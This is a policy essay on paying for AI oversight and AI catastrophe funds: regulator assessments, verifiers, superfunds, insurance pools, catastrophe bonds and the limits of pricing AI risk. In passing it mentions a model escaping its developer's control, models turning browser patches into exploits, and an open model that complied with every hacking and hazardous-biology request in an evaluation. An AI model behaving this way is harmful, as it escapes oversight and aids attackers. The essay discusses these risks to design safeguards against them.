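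Washington Mutual, the largest savings association, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the revenue of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious problems there between 2004 and 2008, but the agency did little to make the bank fix its lending, according to a Senate investigation, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). In a 2008 email, OTS director John Reich called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent." Washington Mutual failed that September with about $307 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history. In 2010 Congress passed a law abolishing OTS, which closed the next year.

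The FDIC also charges banks, but it wanted a lower rating for Washington Mutual, and OTS resisted. If the bank failed, the FDIC would have to pay depositors, while OTS would lose only the bank's fees. This contrast suggests that whether a regulator collects money from banks matters less than whether it bears the loss when supervision fails.

Other evidence points to leniency among competing regulators, though not necessarily because of fees. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied state-chartered banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The study attributed the gap mainly to state regulators' concern for local economies and partly to their smaller resources, and found no support for self-interest as an explanation.

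### When fees protect a regulator

Supporters of fees argue that they free an agency from legislators who want to underfund it, but that depends on whether legislators still control the agency's budget. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies, paid for their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, but until 2008 Congress had to approve the office's budget every year. In 2004, while the office was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, the company's lobbyists tried to get Congress to withhold part of the office's money until it had a new director, according to the office's own 2006 report.

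In 2008 Congress replaced the office with an agency that sets its own charges without an annual vote. This gave the companies one less way to put pressure on their regulator, but it also gave elected legislators one less way to restrain the agency, as budgetary independence usually does.

### The European Union's fee on large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, pay for their own supervision. The European Commission estimates its costs and divides them according to each service's number of users. No provider pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income from the previous year. A company that made a €10 billion profit would pay at most €5 million. One that lost money would pay nothing, however many users it had, and profitable companies would cover the difference.

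Meta, one of the payers, called this unfair, and both it and TikTok sued. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on their 2023 fees. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the decisions themselves, but the court ruled that it should have used a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and member governments can block. The judges objected to this procedure, not to charging platforms for supervision, and left the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct it.

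A similar cap would work poorly for AI. A developer can report a loss because of heavy spending on training even as its models reach more people than ever, and its regulator would still have at least as much work to do.

### New York's charge on AI developers

New York has already passed a fee for AI oversight in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The final version was signed in March 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The act requires developers to report serious safety incidents, and the largest ones must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) will administer it.

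The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to be "assessed in pro rata shares by the department to defray the operating expenses" of administering the law. These companies have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without paying their share.

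"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act does not say in proportion to what. DFS does not appear to have published a formula, though its office opened registration on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The choice could make a large difference. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers shared the bill, two possible rules would give these results:

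| Developer's revenue, with affiliates | Equal shares | Shares by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $2 million | $4.2 million |
| $400 billion | $2 million | $4.2 million |
| $100 billion | $2 million | $1.1 million |
| $40 billion | $2 million | $0.4 million |
| $10 billion | $2 million | $0.1 million |

Neither rule would reward a developer for being careful. DFS could instead bill developers for the hours its staff spend on each one, as the NRC does for applications, so that a company with repeated incidents would pay more. Hourly billing might also discourage companies from reporting incidents.

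New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) has charged for supervision before, but when it began regulating cryptocurrency firms in 2015, it could not legally bill them for its operating costs, as Markets Media's *NY Aims to Collect Supervisory Costs from Virtual Currency Firms* explained. It later proposed billing them five times a year, with the total depending on what it spent on oversight, according to Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense*. For AI, it can charge from the start. New York's procedural law differs from the EU's, but DFS would still be safer from lawsuits if it put its formula into a regulation before sending the first bills.

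Under the Act, DFS can also penalize companies that fail to register or pay their assessments, while the attorney general sues over more serious violations, with penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. The assessment seems to cover DFS's costs but not the attorney general's. If so, the lawyers who bring the largest cases will not depend on the companies for their budget.

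### Verifiers that developers hire

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would rely more on private companies. It would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization with a federal license. The verifier would judge whether the developer was managing catastrophic risks adequately and report at least every six months to the developer and to a new official in the Commerce Department. The requirement would cover developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years.

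The bill would require developers above a lower threshold to pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. They would also pay the government a fee that covers only the cost of registering them. The bill would bar developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the results, and would require the Commerce official to write rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest. Congress's audit office would report on verifiers' independence every year, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The summary lists the RAISE Act among the state laws that the bill is meant to override.

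Legal scholar Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objected that verifiers have an incentive to be lenient so that developers will hire them again. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before 2008, when banks could shop around for the best rating for their securities. A fixed payment does not remove this incentive, because a strict verifier can still lose the next contract. The government could revoke the licenses of lenient verifiers, but Weil pointed out that it would need enough expertise to second-guess them, which supporters of private verification usually assume it lacks.

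There is good experimental evidence that the method of payment matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the regulator instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then cut their pollution.

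The experiment changed several things together, so we cannot tell how much the pool contributed. Checking pollution readings from a chimney is also much easier than checking whether a model might someday help build a weapon. But the change needed for AI would be small. Developers could pay the same money into a pool, and the government could choose the verifiers.

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that approved a dangerous developer would have to pay the resulting claims, much as the FDIC was responsible for protecting Washington Mutual's depositors. Weil conceded that premiums would reflect little of the risk of the most extreme catastrophes, because those would bankrupt the insurer too. An insurer would have no more at stake in those risks than a paid auditor, so the plan includes continued public oversight and liability for false risk assessments.

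### When only about five companies pay

A June 2026 draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The money would come from general revenue, so CAISI would not depend on the developers it tests for this funding. But because an authorization only permits spending, Congress would still have to vote for the money each year. Developers could lobby against that funding, as Fannie Mae lobbied against its regulator.

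Khan put the number of frontier developers at roughly five. If they split a regulator's costs equally, each would pay 20 percent, a larger share than Washington Mutual paid at OTS. But a developer could not threaten New York's office in the same way, because if one left, the other four would each pay 25 percent and the office would still cover its costs. The departing developer would also have to stop developing, deploying and operating frontier models in the state. By contrast, a private verifier with two clients could lose half its income if one switched to a competitor.

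Bargaining over the budget is a greater danger for a public office, because five companies can agree on what to ask for much more easily than 4,200 banks can. But a few million dollars a year would hardly be worth a fight to companies of this size, which would gain far more by limiting what the office can demand from them.

Developers would also have an advantage in expertise. Khan warned that an agency that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whoever understands the technology best, which for frontier models usually means their developers. New York's office hired its first full-time employee, a lawyer from an AI security company, only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office will depend heavily on what developers tell it until it has its own technical staff, which the assessment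 can fund.

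## Proposals for AI risk funds

New York's assessment will pay for oversight of AI developers, but not for any harm their models cause. Researchers, insurers and a law student have proposed ways to pay for that harm.

| Proposal | Who pays, and on what base | When | What releases the money | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Superfund | Developers and large business users, by their share of the harm | After the harm | Public spending on recovery | A state government |
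| Shared residual liability | The other frontier developers, by a formula for riskiness | After the harm | A developer cannot pay for a catastrophe | Nobody until then |
| Government indemnity | Developers of large models, by experts' estimates of the risk | With each training run | A disaster that insurers cannot cover | The federal government |
| Three-tier insurance | Developers, with federal reinsurance for the largest losses | Premiums in advance | Claims, sorted by size | Insurers and an industry pool |
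| Layered backstop | Developers, then the whole industry, then taxpayers | Partly before, mostly after | An officially certified AI catastrophe | Insurers, then nobody until a loss |
| Developers' mutual | Frontier developers, as members | Premiums in advance | Catastrophe claims against a member | An insurer that the developers own |
| Catastrophe bonds | Developers, by a safety index | Yearly, in advance | A court award, a measured event or an industry loss total | A separate company, using investors' money |

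### Billing the industry afterward

Under Frazier's AI Superfund, a state would add up what it spent recovering from AI-related harm and bill the companies that contributed to it. If AI led to more cyberattacks, the developers of the models involved would repay part of the public cost. Large companies that replaced workers with AI too quickly would pay toward retraining and support for families.

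The Vermont law behind this idea charges fossil fuel companies for climate damage in proportion to their emissions, if they emitted more than about a billion metric tons over roughly twenty years. Emissions can be added up across companies because a ton does the same damage whoever releases it, but harms from AI can't be added up this way. Suppose a state spends $200 million recovering from cyberattacks and divides the bill by market share. A developer with 40 percent of the market would owe $80 million, whether its models refused to help the attackers or wrote their code. Frazier thought dividing the bill might be fairly easy because so few companies build the leading models, but conceded that being able to trace the attacks to AI at all was a big assumption.

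Federal courts have since blocked New York's version of the climate law, which would have charged fossil fuel companies $75 billion over 25 years. On August 31, 2026, Chief Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that the Clean Air Act and federal power over foreign affairs overrode the law (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund Ruling Tests State Laws*). Judge Kevin Castel reached the same conclusion on September 23 and permanently barred the state from enforcing it (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*).

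The federal government has also sued to stop Vermont's law, according to a Justice Department announcement reposted by CFW (2026) in *New York Judge Blocks State of New York’s Unconstitutional Climate Superfund Act*. The legal fight is far from over, but Brown (2026) suggested in *Judge blocks NY ‘climate Superfund’ law in closely watched case* that the August ruling could make other states hesitate. Dalban (2026) noted in *Federal Judge Strikes Down New York’s Climate Change Superfund Law* that the ruling came as the Supreme Court prepared to hear a major climate case.

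An AI Superfund would not conflict with the Clean Air Act, but the foreign affairs argument might still apply if a state billed foreign developers or charged for conduct around the world. Congress could also override state charges by passing its own AI law. A federal fund would avoid both problems.

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes charging other frontier developers only for the damages that the responsible developer cannot pay. If a developer caused $50 billion of damage and could pay $20 billion, the others would share the remaining $30 billion. State guaranty funds work in much the same way when an insurer becomes insolvent.

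Moral hazard is lower when the responsible developer must pay everything it has before anyone else contributes. But this rule could destroy a company that was close to a safety breakthrough, or leave its staff and technology to a less careful buyer. Friedman therefore considered starting the shared payments earlier, at a fixed sum, and treating them as loans that the responsible developer must repay.

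Each developer's share would depend on its risk, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Friedman compared this to the FDIC's premiums, which a bank can lower without shrinking. But these three inputs all measure size, so a developer that doubled its safety budget would owe the same share as before unless the formula also included something like audit results.

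The plan also depends on ordinary liability law. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for what people do with their models, there will be few unpaid judgments for the other developers to share.

### A fee for each training run

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers before any harm occurs. Anyone using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join a government program and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover disasters too large for private insurers. Trout's companion paper, which draws on nuclear insurance, argues that developers alone should be strictly liable for such disasters.

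The government once charged nuclear operators for similar protection by multiplying each plant's maximum power by a fixed amount. An operator could lower that fee only by building a smaller reactor. Trout wanted the AI fee to follow the risk, which in its simplest form would mean:

fee = chance of a disaster × estimated damage

A government agency would estimate the damage. The chance would come from a regular survey of independent experts and developers, using a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents answer each question and also predict how everyone else will answer it. They earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. Leaving out some details, the score is:

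score = log(share who gave the answer ÷ share people predicted would give it)

Suppose the survey asks whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a particular disaster. Respondents predict that 25 percent will say yes, but 40 percent do. With natural logarithms, a yes scores log(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47, and a no scores log(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22. The full method also rewards respondents for accurately predicting others' answers.

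This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who has studied the question and concluded that the risk is high will expect a fair number of other experts to agree, and will expect people who disagree to underestimate how common that opinion is. To that person, an honest yes therefore seems likely to be more common than predicted, and so to pay best, as long as most other respondents are honest too.

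The method rewards experts for honesty rather than accuracy. If most of them share the same mistake, they can all earn good scores, because nobody checks their answers against real disasters. Honest guesses are still better than self-serving ones, and this problem is hard to avoid when the disasters have never happened.

Developers have a reason to give self-serving answers. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, lowering its estimated chance from 1 percent to 0.9 percent saves a developer $100 million in fees, and the survey would have to pay enormous rewards to outweigh that. Trout's better solution is to ignore a developer's answers when setting its own fee. The developer could still gain by exaggerating the risk to raise its competitors' fees, so most respondents would need to be independent experts.

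The fee would encourage developers to be more careful only if the survey included questions about particular developers or safeguards. Trout recommended basing the fee on computing power, and the paper's sample question is about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount. If the survey included only that question, a careful developer and a reckless one with equal computing power would pay the same fee.

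Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a matching formula called quadratic financing:

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the developers' contributions to a project. If five developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $25 million, including $20 million from the government. If only one developer contributed, giving $5 million, the government would add nothing. The formula favors research that many developers find useful.

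But money spent on research is not available for victims, so the government might have to compensate them from general revenue. Trout also acknowledged that no government could pay for human extinction. For a risk of that kind, the fee would be useful only if it made the disaster less likely.

### Layers of insurance and a developers' mutual

Other proposals more closely resemble the layers of nuclear coverage. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) called for compulsory liability insurance, an industry pool and federally backed reinsurance. The pool would cover recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and the government would reinsure the rare, extreme ones. Reactor owners, by contrast, pay into the nuclear pool only when an accident is too large for private insurance. Stetler's plan would therefore probably leave the government paying more of the cost of a catastrophe, and developers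 less, than under the nuclear system.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes the same order of payment as the nuclear liability system. Private parties would bear roughly the first $500 million of a loss. The industry would then pay assessments after the event, up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and the federal government would backstop both layers.

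CSIS credits these amounts to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which gives about $500 million and $13 billion as the layers of the nuclear scheme and labels the proportions in its AI diagram as illustrative. The figures are better read as a template taken from the nuclear scheme than as an estimate of what an AI disaster would cost.

Both reports prefer this structure to the federal program for terrorism insurance, which Trout and colleagues describe as a straight subsidy that has produced some moral hazard. In return for promising to cover the largest losses, the government could require better security or more disclosure. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons, which no private evaluator could produce.

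CSIS proposes that Congress prepare the backstop but wait to set its terms until a national database of AI incidents exists. The database would help insurers price common losses, such as those from bad advice or deleted records. It would be much less useful for setting the size of a catastrophe fund, just as decades of small nuclear claims have been little help in estimating the cost of a meltdown.

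China has moved further toward a public reserve. In March 2026, four government bodies called for a national risk-reserve system, with pilots in three regions, to support specialized insurance in priority industries, including AI. According to CSIS, the purpose is to help companies adopt new technology faster, so the system is closer to a subsidy than to a hazard levy.

A mutual insurer would put AI developers in charge of the pool. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) argues that ordinary lawsuits are too slow and usually end in settlements that lawyers draft, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual would set safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and fund shared research.

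One proposal is a mutual insurer for AI developers, modeled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which requires its member utilities to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives the example of the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build with brick. A mutual would know more about its members than an outside insurer could, and the members would have money at stake in each other's safety. They would also share an interest in keeping the standards cheap to meet, so the government would still need to check the standards.

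Several of these writers work for companies that would benefit from a larger AI insurance market. Trout, Kvist and Dattani are at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) discloses that Trout finished its research before joining AIUC, which did not fund it.

The contributors to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* include employees of AIUC, the insurers Generali and QBE, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do not all endorse every claim. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers for AI, sponsored the CSIS report, which recommends licensing such verifiers. A federal backstop would relieve insurers of the losses they least want to cover, though such interests do not make the proposals wrong.

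### Selling the risk to investors

Developers could pay investors to take some of the risk, instead of relying on insurers or each other. Under the plan in AI Frontiers, investors would put money into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets. Developers would pay the investors a yearly return, called a coupon. After a catastrophe, the money would go toward claims and the investors would lose it. A developer with a better score on an independent safety index would pay a lower coupon.

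The plan assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money in an average year and would demand four to six times that amount on top:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support about $357 million of coverage at an annual rate of 14% of the amount covered, or $500 million at 10%. The plan's supporters think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

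A $20 billion bond at the same rates would cost the industry $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year, or $400 million to $560 million for each of the five developers. The expected payout would be only $400 million a year in total. A retrospective premium would cost far less in a normal year, but the bond's cash would already be available when a disaster happened.

Investors in AI catastrophe bonds would probably want a high return, partly because an AI catastrophe could also cause their technology shares to fall. Trout and colleagues noted that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance coverage. Some supporters hope that bond prices would show how dangerous investors think AI is. But developers know much more about their models than investors do, so somebody would still have to inspect the models for the prices to be informative.

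### What a $20 billion pool would cost five developers

The nuclear pool spreads its cost across 95 reactors, while an AI pool might have only five members. The table compares the existing nuclear pool, including its surcharge, with a $20 billion AI pool that five developers share equally:

| | Nuclear pool | AI pool |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 95 reactors | 5 developers |
| Maximum size | $15.8 billion | $20 billion |
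| Most that each member owes | $166 million | $4 billion |
| Each member's share of a payout | About 1% | 20% |

A developer would owe about 24 times as much as the owner of one reactor. The difference is smaller for utilities that own many reactors. An owner of 20 would owe up to $3.3 billion.

Some developers could pay $4 billion fairly easily. Anthropic now takes in about four times that in a quarter. But $4 billion would be 80 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion revenue threshold, and eight years' revenue for one just above the $500 million threshold in New York's RAISE Act.

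Basing each developer's share of the pool on its revenue would be easier on small developers. Of the five companies in the New York example, the one with $10 billion of revenue would owe about $210 million, and the two with $400 billion each would owe about $8.4 billion each. Congress could also let developers pay over seven years, as reactor owners do. An equal share would then be about $570 million a year, but victims would get less than $3 billion from the pool in the first year.

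A small pool is also more exposed to the failure of a member. If the developer that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the other four would have to pay $5 billion each, or the pool would shrink to $16 billion.

On the other hand, a developer would pay 20 percent of the pool's costs for its own disaster, instead of the 1 percent that the owner of a single reactor pays. That gives it a stronger reason to be careful. Its reason to monitor the others depends on how likely it thinks a disaster is. If each of the other four had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of using up the whole pool, a developer would expect to pay:

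4 × 0.00001 × $4 billion = $160,000 a year

At a chance of 1 in 1,000, the expected cost would be $16 million a year, enough to justify a serious inspection program.

Developers cannot buy anything close to $4 billion of insurance today. OpenAI reportedly had coverage of up to $300 million for new AI risks in late 2025, according to CSIS. That is 7.5 percent of its possible share of the pool, and it would not cover the first $500 million layer. Specialist policies for businesses that use AI cover at most $25 million to $50 million. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from ordinary business policies.

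Insurers are most worried that one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said the industry does not yet have enough capacity to cover the companies that build frontier models. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reportedly considered a captive, an insurer that a company owns to cover itself. A captive can organize a developer's savings, but it brings in outside money only if it buys reinsurance.

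Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars in coverage by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. Until then, a law requiring $500 million of private coverage would have to let developers meet part of that requirement with their own money.

### Deciding when a fund should pay

An AI risk fund might borrow its definition of a catastrophe from existing law. California's 2025 frontier AI law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain behavior by an AI model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

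The law uses this definition to decide which risks developers must plan for, so the definition can be vague, but a fund would need a more precise one. If a cyberattack caused a blackout with $300 million of damaged equipment and $5 billion of lost sales, officials would have to decide whether the lost sales counted as property damage. If a faulty model gave bad medical advice in a thousand hospitals, they would have to decide whether that was one incident or a thousand. Under a strict threshold, the fund would also pay for a disaster that injured 51 people but not for one that injured 50.

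The $1 billion threshold is also too low to trigger federal money. Trout and colleagues think private markets could absorb losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. If private insurance covered the first $500 million, the industry pool could start paying at $1 billion instead. A developer whose model caused $800 million of damage would then have to pay the remaining $300 million itself. This would preserve some of its incentive to be careful, but a start-up might not have the money to pay its victims the rest.

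CSIS recommended that a law specify the kind of model failure, the size of the loss and the official who certifies the event, as the Treasury secretary does for terrorism insurance. It cited as a warning the dispute over NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that cost the drug company Merck roughly $1.4 billion. Merck's insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. Merck won an appeal in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

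AI Frontiers suggested a compromise in which a measured technical failure would move the money into escrow, and a court's finding of liability would release it. That would protect the money, but victims would still have to wait for the court. An arrangement like the oil spill fund's would be faster. An official could certify the disaster and begin paying claims within weeks, while the government spent the following years determining which developer, if any, should repay the fund.

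## Where the precedents fail for catastrophic AI risk

Paying claims within weeks helps only if the fund has enough money, and some AI disasters could cost more than any fund could hold. Trout and colleagues describe a catastrophe that causes about $100 billion of direct damage. In their scenario, it could also erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage. A $20 billion pool would pay for about a fifth of the direct damage and almost none of the lost output.

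Levine (2025) pointed out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that in the extreme case of human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, so nobody would pay.

That rules out compensation, but a government could still charge for the risk in advance. US agencies have typically valued preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. For a one-in-a-million chance of that, a corrective tax would be:

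$3,400,000 billion × 0.000001 = $3.4 billion

The largest developers could afford this tax. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the tax would be $340 billion, which would bankrupt most of them. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so legislators would in effect be deciding how much the industry should spend on prevention. They would also have to find prevention that works. Tug escorts and inspections are proven to prevent oil spills, but nobody has yet shown how to keep a very capable model under control.

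Even if a fund is too small to cover the worst catastrophes, it should still cover smaller disasters. A $20 billion pool could pay in full for any disaster costing up to that amount, and such disasters are probably much more likely than extinction.

### Nothing as easy to count as a barrel

Most of the older levies charged by a unit that companies already counted, such as barrels or tons. The obvious units for AI are computing power, revenue and usage, but none of them tracks risk closely.

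The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for states, covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, the same threshold as New York's RAISE Act. But developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Trout would therefore multiply the operations by an estimate of how efficient the training methods are. If methods became three times as efficient, a run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations would count as 1.2 × 10²⁶ and cross the threshold. The government would have to keep updating that estimate, and developers would have a reason to dispute it.

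Usage is a poor measure of risk because dangerous work can cost little. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that one model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the study). A 5 percent levy on usage would collect about $50 per attack, the same as from $1,000 of customer service chats. Revenue mostly measures what a company can pay, and a company that gives its model away may earn very little from it.

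Superfund taxed butane more heavily than arsenic and still raised hundreds of millions of dollars. A levy on computing power or revenue could do the same for an AI risk fund, even though neither is a good measure of risk. The lack of a good measure is a much more serious problem if the levy is also expected to make developers careful.

### No record of past catastrophes

The FDIC could test its formulas on hundreds of failed banks, but an AI fund would have no past catastrophes to test its formulas on. Insurers have trouble estimating even ordinary AI losses.

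Insurers often assess a new risk with nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Five are about whether an insurer can price the risk, two about whether it can offer suitable premiums and coverage limits, and two about law and public policy. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI, which produces text, images and code. It found three outright failures:

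| Criterion | Why generative AI fails it |
|---|---|
| Maximum possible loss | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
| Average loss amount | Losses vary widely, and there are few past cases to average |
| Information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to check how customers use AI, and the riskiest customers may be the keenest to buy coverage |

CSIS judges that five other criteria are under strain and only one is satisfied. (One list in its report includes loss frequency among the failed criteria instead of average loss amount, apparently by mistake.) To show how widely losses vary, CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars an Air Canada chatbot's error cost the airline with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

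The Geneva Association calls its ratings "inherently subjective," and they mainly concern losses to businesses that use AI. It expects that in the medium term those losses will become frequent enough to analyze, but a catastrophe fund must be set up before that kind of evidence exists.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Many existing policies cover AI losses without mentioning AI, which insurers call silent coverage. Abraham and Sharkey expect policies written specifically for AI to follow, just as cyber insurance grew into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They would also analyze each kind of liability separately, so that trouble insuring one kind need not affect coverage for injuries or property damage.

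They are probably right about ordinary losses. More than 90 percent of the businesses in the Geneva Association's survey said they would value the coverage. But insurers are now excluding AI from many of the policies that had covered it without naming it, and cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. CSIS also cites a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and did little to improve their customers' security. Cyber insurers also had several large breaches to learn from, so their success is weak evidence that anyone could price an AI catastrophe.

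Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest producing some of the missing data with an AI version of an exercise from the federal terrorism insurance program. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centers in Virginia and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers in the program have to answer, and at least 90 percent do. The whole terrorism program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year, so a similar exercise for AI would be cheap.

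Modeling a catastrophe's losses would help a fund choose its size, but it would not show how likely the catastrophe is. In one modeled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. The fair yearly premium for a loss of that size would be $2.4 billion if its yearly chance were 1 in 100, but only $24 million if it were 1 in 10,000. An AI fund could charge too much at first and refund the excess, as nuclear insurers do.

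### One flaw, thousands of losses

Insurance usually works because customers have their accidents at different times. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million to an AI error this year. The expected total is $100 million either way, but an insurer's position depends on whether the errors are independent:

| Cause of the losses | Likely total this year | Money the insurer should have ready |
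|---|---|---|
| Separate errors at each business | Between $70 million and $130 million | About $130 million |
| One flaw in a model they all use | Nothing, or $10 billion with a 1 percent chance | $10 billion |

The second case is a realistic concern because, according to Trout and colleagues, three companies' models account for more than 80 percent of deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and identifies this concentration as the clearest new limit on what insurers can cover.

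A fund that charges developers avoids part of this problem. When one model fails, an insurer with 10,000 business customers faces 10,000 claims at once, but a developers' pool would treat the failure as one accident by one member, as the nuclear pool would treat a meltdown. CSIS doubts that the nuclear comparison holds, because reactors sit in known places under one regulator, while a model runs inside thousands of businesses with no regulator in common. That would make the damage harder to certify and count, but the members who owe money would be no harder to find, since there are fewer frontier developers than reactors.

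A pool of about five developers would barely spread each loss, and its members could all run short of money at once, as coal companies did.

The terrorism program spreads its costs much more widely. The government pays most of the largest losses. When total losses fall below a certain amount, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later commercial insurance premiums. An AI version could raise far more than five developers could pay. But a bakery that had never used AI would help pay for a developer's accident, and the developer would have less reason to prevent it.

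### Attackers whose developers would not pay

A developers' fund collects nothing from companies outside it, and attackers are free to use those companies' models. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

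Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's help. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, led by GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, based on tests of two slightly older open models by Britain's AI Security Institute. So if a closed model gains a dangerous hacking skill in January, attackers may be able to download an open model with a similar skill by August.

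Z.ai's model may also be more likely to comply with attackers' requests. An earlier version refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks in one evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An American levy could therefore charge developers whose models refuse such requests while missing those whose models fulfill them.

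Congress partly solved a similar problem for Superfund by taxing imported chemicals, but AI models can be downloaded from abroad without passing through customs. The Future of Life Institute's bill relies on liability instead. A frontier developer that released a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that followed, and the bill would cover foreign developers if the harm happened in the state. But the money could be hard to collect from a company in China. An international fund could help, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that rivalry between governments makes the necessary cooperation difficult.

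Even a domestic case may be hard to prove. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) notes that it can be difficult to show whether AI was involved in an incident, and a victim might also have to show which model the attacker used.

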